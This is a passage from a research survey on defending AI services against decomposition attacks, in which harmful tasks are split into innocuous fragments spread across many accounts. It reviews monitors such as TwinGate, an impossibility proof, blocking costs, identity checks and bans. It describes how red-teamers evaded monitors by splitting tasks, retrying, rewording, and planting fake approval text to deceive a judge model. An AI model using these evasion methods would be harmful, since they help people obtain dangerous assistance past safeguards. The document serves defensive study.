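The background traffic is a more serious weakness. It came from ordinary software and web tasks, while the attacks were exercises like those security students solve in competitions. The researchers treated all such exercises as forbidden for the test, though they don't argue that a real service should. A group full of security work was therefore almost certainly an attack in the test, but on a real service it might be students taking a university course.

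### Two months of trying to beat the monitor

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion score and group of each request, start again under a new identity, and wipe the monitor's memory of their own attempts. Real attackers would have much less information.

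The exercise exposed two general weaknesses. The monitor could split requests from one task across several neighbouring groups if their wording differed enough, and then no group looked suspicious enough for a prompt review. The researchers changed the monitor to consider a set of nearby groups instead of only the closest. The monitor also kept ambiguous requests in a group's memory for too long, which hurt innocent users by making later requests look suspicious. The final version removes duplicates and shows the judge only the strongest evidence.

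Some attackers tried to deceive the judge by planting text in their conversations that looked like an official approval. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation.

The researchers were surprised that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to catch. People who try to jailbreak a model rarely succeed on the first try. They adjust a failed attempt and try again, often under a new identity, and the variants resemble each other. The judge evaluates these related attempts together, while a standard monitor evaluates only one. The judge flagged requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, whereas more text in the same conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

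This matters for strike counts because a new account normally starts with no record of earlier failures, but a monitor that groups requests by content keeps that record. The effect may be weaker on a real service, since six people who make 100,000 attempts at a shared set of exercises leave far more related requests to find than someone who needs only six answers and gets them all on the first try.

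### Searching by purpose instead of topic

An ordinary embedding model groups texts by subject, so it would separate the robot builder's questions about batteries from those about motors. Two research teams have tried to train models that group requests by the task they serve.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed the worst case for a defender: a stream of anonymous requests with no accounts, addresses or sessions. They collected 8,681 harmful aims and had three language models split them into fragments. All the fragments of one aim, and the original request for the whole thing, received the same label. Training then pulled requests with the same label together. For a harmful request *i*, the quantity that training reduces is

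*L*ᵢ = −average over *p* of log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/τ) ],

where each *z* is a request's vector, *p* runs over the other requests with the same label, and *j* runs over all the other requests in the batch. The product *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ measures similarity, and τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch holds one related fragment and two unrelated requests, and τ is 0.1. If all three have a similarity of 0.2 to request *i*, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. Raising the related fragment's similarity to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.005.

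Harmless requests appear in the sum but never as request *i*, so training separates them from the harmful groups without grouping them tightly with each other. When Sun and colleagues also pulled harmless requests together, the results became much worse. Leaving out the original harmful request also worsened the results. A question about wiring and one about insurance may have little in common, but training can bring them together through their connection to the same underlying aim.

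TwinGate uses two encoders, models that turn text into vectors. The first is an ordinary encoder that the researchers did not retrain. If it finds that a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, which stops common harmless questions from forming a dense group and triggering an alarm. If there is no near-repeat, the second encoder, which the researchers retrained, finds the earlier request with the closest purpose. TwinGate blocks the new request if the similarity passes a threshold, without having a language model read the two requests together.

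One close match is enough for a block. Sun and colleagues also tried requiring more than one. The table gives the results with false positives held below 0.2% of harmless requests.

| Close matches required | Harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match, an attacker therefore received between one and two answers on average before the first block. A task counted as interrupted if TwinGate blocked any of its fragments, even if the attacker could have managed without that answer or asked for it again.

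In a separate test, an automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time against an undefended model and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. Retrying against TwinGate made no real difference, because each failed attempt stayed in memory and made the next easier to recognise, much as in the red-team exercise. The attacker succeeded 16% to 18% of the time when it reworded its fragments or had full access to the retrained encoder.

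A shared memory also creates a new risk that one user's requests can affect what happens to another's. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who filled the memory with requests designed to get later harmless users blocked, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. Even without an attacker, TwinGate's repetition rule could still spread mistakes, because if it wrongly blocks one person's question, it will block the next person who asks nearly the same thing.

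On four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, compared with roughly 200 for filters built on ordinary language models. Memory limits it more than speed does. One of those processors can hold about six million requests, which a service running at full speed would fill in an hour. With room for only a quarter of the traffic, merging similar old requests preserved most of the detection ability, which would extend that hour to about four. Covering a task spread over weeks would take far more hardware or much heavier merging.

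Liao and colleagues trained a small search model, with 22 million parameters, on pairs of fragments from the same task, using fragments of other tasks as contrasts. Half of the 1,548 main training tasks were harmless, although the researchers added 600 more harmful ones. The model therefore learns which requests belong together, whether or not the task is harmful. A separate judge then decides whether it is harmful, whereas TwinGate treats closeness itself as the evidence of harm.

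The provider could let the model search the history of every account rather than just one. The main retrieval test used reworded fragments so that the model could not rely on shared phrases. On average, the model's top ten results included 65% of the fragments that belonged with a given fragment. The same model without the special training found 53%, and a general-purpose model more than 25 times as large found 59%.

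Better search would probably help some judges very little. Qwen3-8B identified 74% of harmful fragments when the search model chose five fragments to show it, and 77% when the researchers gave it five that definitely belonged to the same task, so most of its misses were due to its own errors rather than the search model's.

With the search model's results, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 78 of 903 harmless fragments, or 8.6%. Its high precision depended on more than half of the test fragments being harmful. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce over 1,100 false flags for each correct one. Qwen3-14B, which flagged fragments less readily, had a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

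The judge's instructions may have contributed to these errors. They include the claim that the requests all come from one larger task, which the judge has to infer, and a rule to answer "benign" if the topics are clearly unrelated. The claim is false when the search has grouped requests from several strangers, and a judge that treats it as true will look for a common plan.

The three designs report results in different units, so the figures in this table don't rank them.

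| Design | Why requests count as related | Who decides | Caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | Similar content | Language model reads the group | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations |
| TwinGate | Similar to fragments of one harmful aim | Similarity threshold | About 77% of harmful tasks | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Liao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Likely to serve the same task | Language model reads the matches | 74% of harmful fragments | 8.6% of fragments |

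TwinGate's false-positive rate looks much lower than the online monitor's, but part of the difference arises because the two rates use different units. If a harmless conversation contains ten requests and each has a 0.2% chance of being falsely blocked, about 2% of such conversations will include at least one false block.

### When strangers resemble a campaign

All three designs assume that fragments of the same task recognisably resemble each other. In these tests they usually did. Even the small search model without special training ranked another fragment of the same task first 88% of the time, among 50,000 requests from real users. But language models wrote nearly all the fragments, and some of the resemblance may come from how those models split a task.

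Sun and colleagues guarded against this problem by using the same three models to split harmless tasks, so the style of splitting could not reveal which tasks were harmful. TwinGate's results also fell only slightly on fragments from a model whose output they had left out of training. But that model was closely related to one they had kept, so the test provides little evidence of how well TwinGate handles tasks that a person divides by hand. A knowledgeable person might also ask for pieces with so little in common that no search by content would connect them.

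The opposite error is to group unrelated people. Students who share an assignment ask related questions from different accounts in the same week, and together they may cover every part of a topic. Liao and colleagues' hardest test added lookalike requests from other tasks. The five search models they compared ranked another fragment of the same task first for 88% to 96% of harmless fragments, but for only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. Many of the wrong matches may have come from other harmful tasks, so the judge could still reach the right verdict. But a provider that used such matches to decide which accounts belong to one person would often be wrong.

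This makes TwinGate's low false-positive rate less reassuring. The harmless requests used to test it came from general collections of instructions, and the researchers had removed any that a safety classifier flagged, so few would have resembled a fragment of a harmful task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the online monitor against harmless requests for the same pieces an attacker would ask for, and both did much worse.

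Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used real chat logs to study campaigns that tried to copy a model using 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Khilar found that a monitor misses any campaign whose accounts look less unusual, as a group, than that week's most unusual group of harmless accounts. In the final test, three detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But because the detectors recognised coordination and could not tell its purpose, they also raised the alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks when ten accounts were only running a standard mathematics test on the model.

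The accounts in these campaigns also made up at least 14% of the accounts the detectors examined. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. A single harmful task split across accounts might take a handful of requests, so it would presumably be even harder to detect this way.

Grouping also changes who suffers from a mistake. The online monitor refuses the newest request in a suspicious group, which may come from a student who happened to ask after a misuser did. If the provider recorded the refusal as a strike, the student's account would be penalised mostly for other people's behaviour. It would be fairer to record the suspicion against the group, use it to start a review, and penalise an account only for what its own requests show or for independent evidence that it belongs to the campaign. The review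 would still raise privacy objections, because it means reading strangers' conversations together.

Independent evidence can also make the search much more accurate. Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, as a provider might have after matching payment or device records, and used it to find others whose requests deviated from normal traffic in the same direction. The detector recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, but it was given the total number of accounts and used thresholds chosen with hindsight.

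## What cannot be detected when accounts cannot be linked

Suppose three accounts each ask an AI service one question. The first asks for A, the second for B and the third for C. Each answer is harmless alone, but someone who has all three can use them to cause harm. In one case, a single person controls the accounts and combines the answers on their own computer. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers, and nobody has more than one answer.

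The service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times in both worlds. A monitor that relies on this record must therefore act the same way in both. Allowing all three requests lets an attack through in the first world, while blocking one turns away an innocent stranger in the second.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* turns this thought experiment into a proof. Bowen Sun, who also led the work on TwinGate, wrote the paper with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. The proof goes through the record one request at a time. The first request is the same in both worlds, so the monitor makes the same decision about it. The two records therefore still match when the second request arrives, so the second decision is the same too, and so on to the end. This also holds for a monitor that decides partly at random, because the proof gives it the same random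 numbers in both worlds.

The result depends on three premises: no single account receives enough to complete the task, someone combines the answers where the service can't observe it, and nothing in the service's record depends on whether the answers are combined. The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because people who run several accounts often leave traces, such as a shared server. The researchers let the monitor use every such trace, so their result applies to accounts for which no reliable trace remains.

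### What the argument rules out

The service can't tell the two worlds apart by analysing the same record more cleverly. It could summarise the requests, score them with a better classifier, examine the numbers inside the model, draft a reply and read it, or retrain its monitor on the traffic. Each result would be the same in both worlds because it would be computed from the same record. Reading the draft reply can still help the service decide how much to reveal, but it can't help identify who will combine the answers.

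For the same reason, a provider can't work out from its own logs how often distributed attacks succeed. If it sometimes releases a complete set of answers, different success rates could produce the same logs.

Information from outside the record, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy report of what someone did with the answers, could still distinguish the two worlds. The two worlds also need not be equally likely. Suppose an attacker attempts this task in one week out of 10,000. If harmless strangers ask for each of A, B and C in one week out of 100, independently, all three requests coincide in one week out of a million. A week with all three is then about 100 times as likely to contain an attack as a coincidence. If strangers instead ask for each of them in half of all weeks, the coincidence happens in one week out of eight and is 1,250 times as likely as an attack. The provider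 can't be certain in either case, but in the first it has good reason to investigate.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, makes a similar distinction for a different problem, whether a model's reply has leaked another customer's data. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations they catch and the share of harmless cases they pass. For any monitor that reads a single record,

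best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV.

TV is the total variation distance between harmless and harmful records. It is 0 if both kinds follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap. At 0, no monitor can beat a coin toss, and at 0.2 the best possible score is 60%.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors. They all scored about 50% at a distance of 0, which is the best possible score there. They averaged only 60.9% at a distance of 1, where a 20-line program made no mistakes. Telling the models what to look for closed most of the gap between them and the program, but made no difference at a distance of 0. A monitor can fail because it lacks information or because it uses information badly, and a better model or prompt can fix only the second problem.

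### The cost of stopping one attempt

Sun's team then calculated how well a provider could do if nothing in the record indicated which requests belonged to the attacker. They imagined an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power and complete memory. It has exact information about what each request provides and access to every link the service has made between accounts. No real monitor that works from the same record can do better.

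The key assumption is that every request for a given function is equally likely to be the attacker's, whatever the monitor has observed. A function here means one piece of what a harmful task requires.

Suppose the quiz-show contestant again asks about the prize box's size, colour and shelf from three accounts. In the same week 40 fans ask about its size, 25 about its colour and 10 about its shelf. Blocking any one of the contestant's questions is enough to stop her. The shelf is the cheapest choice, because blocking all 11 questions about it turns away only ten fans. If the provider is willing to turn away three fans on average, it can stop her at most 30% of the time, because a rule with a 30% chance of blocking her question about the shelf has the same chance of blocking each of the other ten. In general,

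minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of harmless requests that the provider blocks during one attack campaign. *D* is the number of harmless requests for each harmful task's least-requested function, added up over all the tasks. The quiz has one task, and its *D* is 10. With several tasks, the formula gives the attacker's chance on the task the provider protects worst.

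A provider could reach this minimum by tossing one weighted coin for each campaign to decide whether to block every request for the cheapest function of every task or block nothing. Tossing a separate coin for each task would be worse. If the provider stops each of two tasks half the time, an attacker satisfied with either one succeeds 50% of the time with a shared coin and 75% with separate coins. Nobody would run a service this way, but the example proves that the formula does not overstate the minimum.

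In the researchers' collection of 11,393 harmless requests, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of them. If the provider blocked only 1%, or about 114 requests, attacks on the worst-protected task would succeed about 94% of the time. The average success rate over all tasks can be lower if the provider leaves some of them unprotected. Stopping attacks on the quarter of tasks that require the least blocking would mean blocking 2.2% of harmless requests.

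The formula assumes that no two tasks need the same function. Overlap helps the provider because one block can then disrupt several tasks. When the researchers let 80% of the functions overlap, the cost of stopping every attack fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

### Regular customers and newcomers

A provider can do much better if it can observe a difference between harmless users and attackers, such as harmless users returning under the same account. Suppose a fan club sends 200 questions about the shelf from one account, while the contestant asks once from a new one. A rule that blocks the first such question from any new account would stop the contestant's only attempt, and it would block just one of the club's 200 questions, or 0.5%.

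The researchers replayed the same harmless requests under different assumptions about who had sent them. When the requests for each function came from one stable group, the provider could stop every one-attempt attack by blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. When each harmless user arrived through a new account, it had to block 17.5% of them to do the same.

They also sampled hundreds of arrangements between these extremes. When a rule based on new accounts blocked 1% of harmless requests, 80% of attacks still succeeded in the median arrangement, and between 36% and 91% did in nine out of ten arrangements. In a set with coarser groups, a similar rule could stop every attack while blocking a median of less than 0.1% of harmless requests. Such a rule can therefore work very well or hardly at all, depending on how harmless users spread their requests over accounts. Public data don't show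 which arrangement is closest to a real service.

Even when such a rule works well on average, its mistakes fall on newcomers. A student who opens an account to ask a single question would not get an answer, while the fan club would hardly notice the rule.

### When a blocked user can ask again

The rule for new accounts looks cheap because one block ends the attack. If the attacker can try again, the provider has to keep blocking, and it must treat harmless people in the same position the same way. With up to *R* attempts at each function, the formula becomes

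minimum attack success = max{0, 1 − β / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)β])}.

Here β is the share of harmless requests, counting retries, that the provider blocks. The quantity *d*, which corresponds to *D*, is the share of harmless questions that the provider would have to refuse completely to stop every attack, counting each question and its retries as one.

In the median arrangement above, *d* is 0.0506. If the provider blocks 1% of harmless requests and allows one attempt, attack success is 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80%. With 16 attempts, the expression in square brackets is 16 − 15 × 0.01 = 15.85. Multiplying this by 0.0506 gives 0.802, so attack success is 1 − 0.01/0.802, or about 98.8%.

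| Attempts allowed | Minimum attack success at 1% denial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% |
| 4 | 95.0% |
| 8 | 97.5% |
| 16 | 98.8% |

Refusing a question completely now takes 16 blocks instead of one, so a fixed number of blocks covers about a sixteenth as many questions. The favourable case with stable groups also gets worse, with its minimum success rate rising from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with 16.

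Part of this rise comes from how the formula counts harm to honest users. If the provider counts only the people who never get an answer, the minimum becomes 1 − *f*/*d*, where *f* is the share of harmless questions that it refuses on every attempt, and the number of retries no longer matters. Refusing 1% of harmless questions on every attempt then leaves attack success at 80%, whether users get one attempt or 16. Under the original measure, which counts each refused request, the same policy with 16 attempts blocks about 14% of harmless requests. Someone who receives 16 refusals for one question is surely worse off than someone who receives one, though probably not 16 times worse off.

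The calculation also assumes that harmless users retry as persistently as attackers. If most harmless users gave up after two refusals, a long series of attempts would itself be evidence of misuse, provided the service could link the attempts.

Random blocking of individual requests has a more basic weakness, which is that attackers can retry. If a task needs four functions and each request has a 50% chance of getting through, an attacker succeeds about 6% of the time with one attempt per function and 88% of the time with five. With more attempts, success approaches certainty unless the provider blocks at least one necessary function entirely, which also shuts out every harmless user who needs it.

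Attackers can also learn from whether the service allows or blocks each request. The provider gets no comparable feedback, because a block doesn't show whether the request came from an attacker or an ordinary user. In simulations, median attack success was 47% for an attacker who ignored this feedback and 99% for one who used it. The simulations assumed that the service kept no record of earlier attempts. In their own tests, TwinGate and the online monitor got better at catching an attacker as failed attempts accumulated, so 99% may be too high for a service that keeps such a record.

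### Ten policies and 91 tasks

The formulas describe an ideal monitor. To test real ones, the researchers built 91 programming tasks related to cybersecurity, which together require 365 functions. Two commercial models had refused every task when asked to complete it in full. The researchers then had language models write harmless requests for the same functions and kept those whose answers passed the same software tests. These are the 11,393 "matched" requests.

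The main evaluation used 21 of the tasks, 2,491 of the matched requests, and 720,000 ordinary requests from a public collection of chat logs. A policy was acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary ones. The researchers set each policy's threshold on separate tasks before the final test, so some policies exceeded one of these limits in that test. The table shows results for one attempt.

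| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
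| Judge with a ledger of neutral summaries | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching to known functions | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of functions | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

The best policy within both caps left attack success at 97.6%. It blocked 0.651% of the attacker's requests and 0.641% of the matched harmless requests for the same functions. An attacker's request was only about 1.5% more likely to be blocked than a harmless one, so these blocks would be almost worthless as evidence if a provider recorded them as strikes.

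Five of the eight scores the researchers examined separated requests for these functions from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more, but they could not separate an attacker's requests for the functions from anyone else's.

The last policy in the table used a perfect list of the functions each request provided and kept one tally for the whole service. It refused any request that would complete the set of functions needed for a task, even if other users had received the earlier ones. One function of each task therefore became unavailable to everyone. Each task needed about four functions, which helps explain why the policy blocked more than a fifth of matched requests. With hindsight, the provider could have stopped the same attacks by blocking 17.1% of them, but real-time monitoring can't take future requests into account.

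A hypothetical monitor that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests. When the researchers gave the same perfect knowledge to a monitor that kept a separate tally for each group of linked accounts, every attack from new accounts succeeded.

Even with looser caps that let a policy block up to 10% of matched requests, the best policy left attack success at 68%. On 11 families of tasks that were not used to build or tune the policies, every policy that stayed within both caps left attack success at 99% or more. The judge with a running summary cut attack success to 2.5%, but it blocked 65% of matched requests.

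A single retry undid the few good results. In one version of the test, two simple policies held the average attack success rate to 9% and 0% while staying within the caps, probably because the researchers had worded the original attack requests differently from the harmless ones. With two attempts, the success rate rose to about 99% against both policies.

### How fair the retest was

The four policies with language-model judges, including the adapted online monitor, were at a serious disadvantage because the judges read only the first 400 characters of each request. The harmless requests were typically over 6,000 characters long and opened with background, so in all but three of the 2,491, the excerpt ended before the actual question began. The judge was a small model with 2 billion parameters, because a larger one would have cost too much to run on so many requests.

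The researchers found this problem themselves when they removed the background passage and the judges' scores no longer distinguished the original attack requests from the harmless ones. This result supports their main argument, but it doesn't show how well a stronger judge would have done with the full text.

TwinGate had a similar problem. As first adapted, it processed less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers corrected this, it recognised the relevant functions moderately well (AUC 0.78). But it scored nearly all requests for these functions as almost identical to an earlier request, so no threshold within the caps blocked any of them. Some thresholds met the 1% cap on matched requests but blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

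The individual scores for earlier monitors are therefore weak evidence of those monitors' best performance. The result for perfect knowledge is much stronger, because that policy did not depend on reading. Even a monitor that made no reading errors would have had the same choice between letting attacks through and refusing harmless users.

### Objections to the result

The most important assumption, that harmless requests look just like the attacker's, was built into the test. In each replay, the researchers chose which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker and rotated that choice evenly, so a monitor could not learn to prefer one request over another. This is a fair way to check the formulas, but it can't show that real attackers resemble real harmless users so closely.

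The tasks are also synthetic and come from one field. The researchers started with 491 and kept the 262 for which both the pieces and the assembled program worked. Splitting therefore failed for nearly half of the original tasks even with no defence in place, and the attack success rates exclude those failures.

The number of harmless users who want the same functions also matters. On the 11 unfamiliar families, with only one matched harmless request for each of the attacker's, two policies within the caps reduced the attacker's success rate to 40% and 65% with one attempt. With five attempts, it rose to 84% and 100%. With so few harmless requests, a policy may stay under the cap partly by luck. In the theory, if no harmless user wants a function that the dangerous task requires, the provider can block it without refusing any harmless user. Some dangerous tasks may include such a function,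 but the test excluded those tasks by design.

A provider might also reject the 1% cap. It applies only to people who ask for one of the listed functions, and they may be a tiny part of a service's traffic. In one of the researchers' traffic mixes, their requests made up 0.061% of all harmless requests. Blocking a quarter of those would affect about one harmless request in 6,400. Many people would accept that if the harm were a pandemic, provided the service had a complete list of dangerous tasks and could recognise every function.

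The researchers prefer their own measure because a large volume of unrelated traffic can hide how much a policy burdens legitimate users. They have a point, since a biologist who can't get an answer is no better off because millions of other people asked about something else. But choosing a measure partly means judging how to weigh severe harm to many people against inconvenience to a few, and the theorem can't settle that.

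Finally, in the formulas, the attacker can open any number of new accounts without expense or effort. On a real service, each account may require a phone number, a payment or an identity check. If a block also made the attacker abandon an account, 16 attempts at each of four functions could use up dozens of accounts.

### Why other monitors did better

The successful monitors described in earlier sections had either a link between requests or a difference between attackers and harmless users to work with, and this test removed both.

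| Monitor | Reported result | What made detection possible |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* | AUC of about 0.95 on split tasks | The whole task is in one transcript |
| TurnGate | Missed 18% of attacks | The whole dialogue and the draft reply are available |
| Stateful buffer | AUC of 0.86 | All of a user's requests come from one account |
| Online monitor | Caught 65.8% of campaigns, with 1.47% false positives | Most harmless traffic concerns other subjects |
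| TwinGate | Interrupted 77% of tasks, with under 0.2% false positives | Few harmless requests seek the same pieces |

The first three results don't conflict with the impossibility proof, because Shen and colleagues gave their TurnGate monitor requests that were already linked, and Brown and colleagues did the same with their stateful buffer. If the person in the opening example had sent A, B and C from one account, the record would have differed from the one that three strangers leave.

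The last two monitors are harder to reconcile, because they were meant for attacks spread over accounts. Both depend on harmless users rarely asking for the same combination of things as attackers. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* states that the fragments must leave enough repeated, related evidence and that harmless traffic must not obscure it. Few harmless requests resembled the attacks in that study's simulated traffic or in Sun and colleagues' first test of TwinGate. The later test added many harmless users who wanted the same functions, and a cluster of related requests no longer revealed much about who had sent them.

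Some pieces of a dangerous task are probably requested by many people, and others by very few. Thousands of programmers need a function that sorts files or checks a password, so a provider learns little about a user from a request for one. A combination of unusual laboratory questions could be rare enough that three unconnected accounts asking them in one week would deserve a closer look. A provider could measure how common each piece is by choosing some dangerous tasks and counting how many apparently unrelated accounts ask for each part. None of these studies had access to the live traffic needed for this count.

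## Identity checks and the cost of a new account

In the previous section's formulas, an attacker can open new accounts for free. If that is true, a banned misuser loses almost nothing, because they can return minutes later with a clean record. A ban sets them back by roughly the cost of opening another account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists reliable identity linkage and a cost for each new identity among the defences that its impossibility proof does not rule out.

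### One actor, many identities

Douceur described the general problem for peer-to-peer networks (*The Sybil Attack*, 2002), in which computers deal with each other directly and no central body keeps a list of members. Such networks often guard against dishonest members by giving the same job to several computers, but this protection fails if one owner controls them all. Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the label by which others know it. An entity carries out a Sybil attack when it forges several identities.

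Without a trusted authority, members can test a newcomer only by what it can do, such as solving a puzzle that takes up most of an ordinary computer's capacity. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, even one ordinary computer can pass as any number of members, because it can solve the puzzles one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like.

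An AI provider is a central authority, so these results don't rule out reliable accounts on its service. But the provider needs a way to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for giving each entity exactly one identity. In practice, doing so takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive for a large system.

AI services let new users join at any time, so a sign-up test can limit repeat accounts only if it requires something the same person can't use twice. A passport meets this requirement if the provider can recognise it the second time, but a computational puzzle doesn't, because a computer that has solved one can solve another the next day.

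### When a ban is a small fee

Suppose a harmful task needs 40 answers, and the provider bans each account after a certain number of them. The figures in this table are invented. The delay is how long the misuser waits before a new account works.

| Sign-up requires | Price and delay per account | Answers before a ban | Accounts needed | Total price | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | $1, 10 minutes | 20 | 2 | $2 | 20 minutes |
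| Email address | $1, 10 minutes | 4 | 10 | $10 | 100 minutes |
| Phone number and card | $30, 1 day | 20 | 2 | $60 | 2 days |
| Phone number and card | $30, 1 day | 4 | 10 | $300 | 10 days |
| Identity document | $500, 5 days | 4 | 10 | $5,000 | 50 days |

Faster bans and more expensive accounts multiply each other's effect. Banning five times as fast raises the cost of the accounts needed for a fraud from $2 to $10, making each account thirty times as expensive raises it to $60, and doing both raises it to $300. Someone who expected to earn $200 from the fraud would treat $2, $10 or $60 as a business expense but give up at $300.

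None of these prices would stop a group prepared to spend $100,000. The delay might matter more, but the group can avoid most of it by opening all ten accounts on the same day, which cuts the total wait from 50 days to five.

Escalation has a similar weakness, because a misuser with nine spare accounts moves to the next one when an account is suspended for a week. The same suspension is a real penalty for someone with only one account.

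The figures in the table also hold only if the provider detects the misuse. In the earlier three-strike example, a misuser who sent 40 fragments had about a 5% chance of a ban. If a replacement account cost $500, the threat of a ban would add only $25 to the expected cost of the task. The misuser would still have to pay $500 for the first account, so in this case the identity check would deter them much more through that initial cost than through the threat of a ban.

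Identity checks also burden honest customers. If a check takes ten minutes, a million customers spend about 167,000 hours on it. This is one reason to ask for documents only when a customer wants something sensitive.

### Measuring bans in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include bans in an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The provider suspends, then warns, then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and an identity check makes it hard for them to open another account.

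The developer measures the safeguards with two red teams, groups it pays to attack its own system. One team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and may split them into parts. The system notifies these testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and the developer adds a penalty to the time they have spent. The other team tries to get past the identity check, and the developer uses its results to set the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use.

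The model turns this time into risk with the equation

*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*).

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt has succeeded after a given time, *r* is the number of answers received, *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time lost to safeguards while getting those answers. A novice with a guarded model reaches the same chance of success as one with an unguarded model, but *E*(*r*) later. The risk depends on how many people would keep going that long.

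Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 80 answers and asks for four a day. An unguarded model would supply them in 20 days. If the provider bans the novice six times and the novice takes five days to return each time, the task takes 50 days. Suppose also that 60% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 50, and that 5% of those who finish succeed. The success rate per attempt then falls from 3% to 0.75%. If 0.5% would have succeeded without any AI, the model's uplift falls from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25.

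The result depends heavily on how soon people give up, which the developer has to take from expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it suits harms that take weeks of interaction better than harms that take a few requests. If the red team split a task so that nothing was flagged, it would also face no ban penalties, however good the identity check was. The model covers only novices with limited money, not state-backed groups.

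### What each signal proves

A provider can connect a returning user to a banned account through several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can miss a link | How it can link strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone could charge this card | One person may have several cards | Families and companies share cards |
| Phone number | Someone could receive a message at this number that day | One person may have several numbers | Phone companies reassign old numbers |
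| Device | Two accounts seem to have used the same machine | People replace devices and own several | Households and libraries share machines |
| Network address | Two accounts used the same connection | Addresses change | Whole offices and universities share one |
| Photo ID and selfie | The holder of the document took part in the check | Someone else may use the account afterwards | Rarely, through errors in matching |
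| Vetting of an organisation | The organisation exists and does the work it describes | One member may misuse access meant for the team | All members share one approval |

The first four are easy to collect and inconvenience honest users very little. A match shows that two accounts have something in common, but not necessarily that the same person uses both. Several matches are much better evidence than one, unless they have the same innocent cause, such as a family that shares a card and a computer.

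Douceur warned that a system that identifies participants by network address relies on whoever hands out the addresses. In his example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of a storage network's protection against fake participants. Providers that rely on device signals face the same risk when a browser maker changes what device information websites can read.

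A photo ID is stronger evidence because most people have only a few and can't easily get more. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* comes close to Douceur's ideal of one identity per entity, since a person can verify only one account or organisation and may lose access by trying to verify more. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical government document, and sometimes a live selfie, when a user wants certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Anthropic doesn't specify there whether the same document can verify a second account, or whether it compares new documents with those of banned users. Without such a comparison, a banned user could pass the check again with their own genuine ID.

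### Reserving sensitive functions for vetted users

A provider can also restrict who gets help with sensitive work, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do for cybersecurity. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered three tiers of access to later Mythos models, with fewer blocks on security work.

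| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

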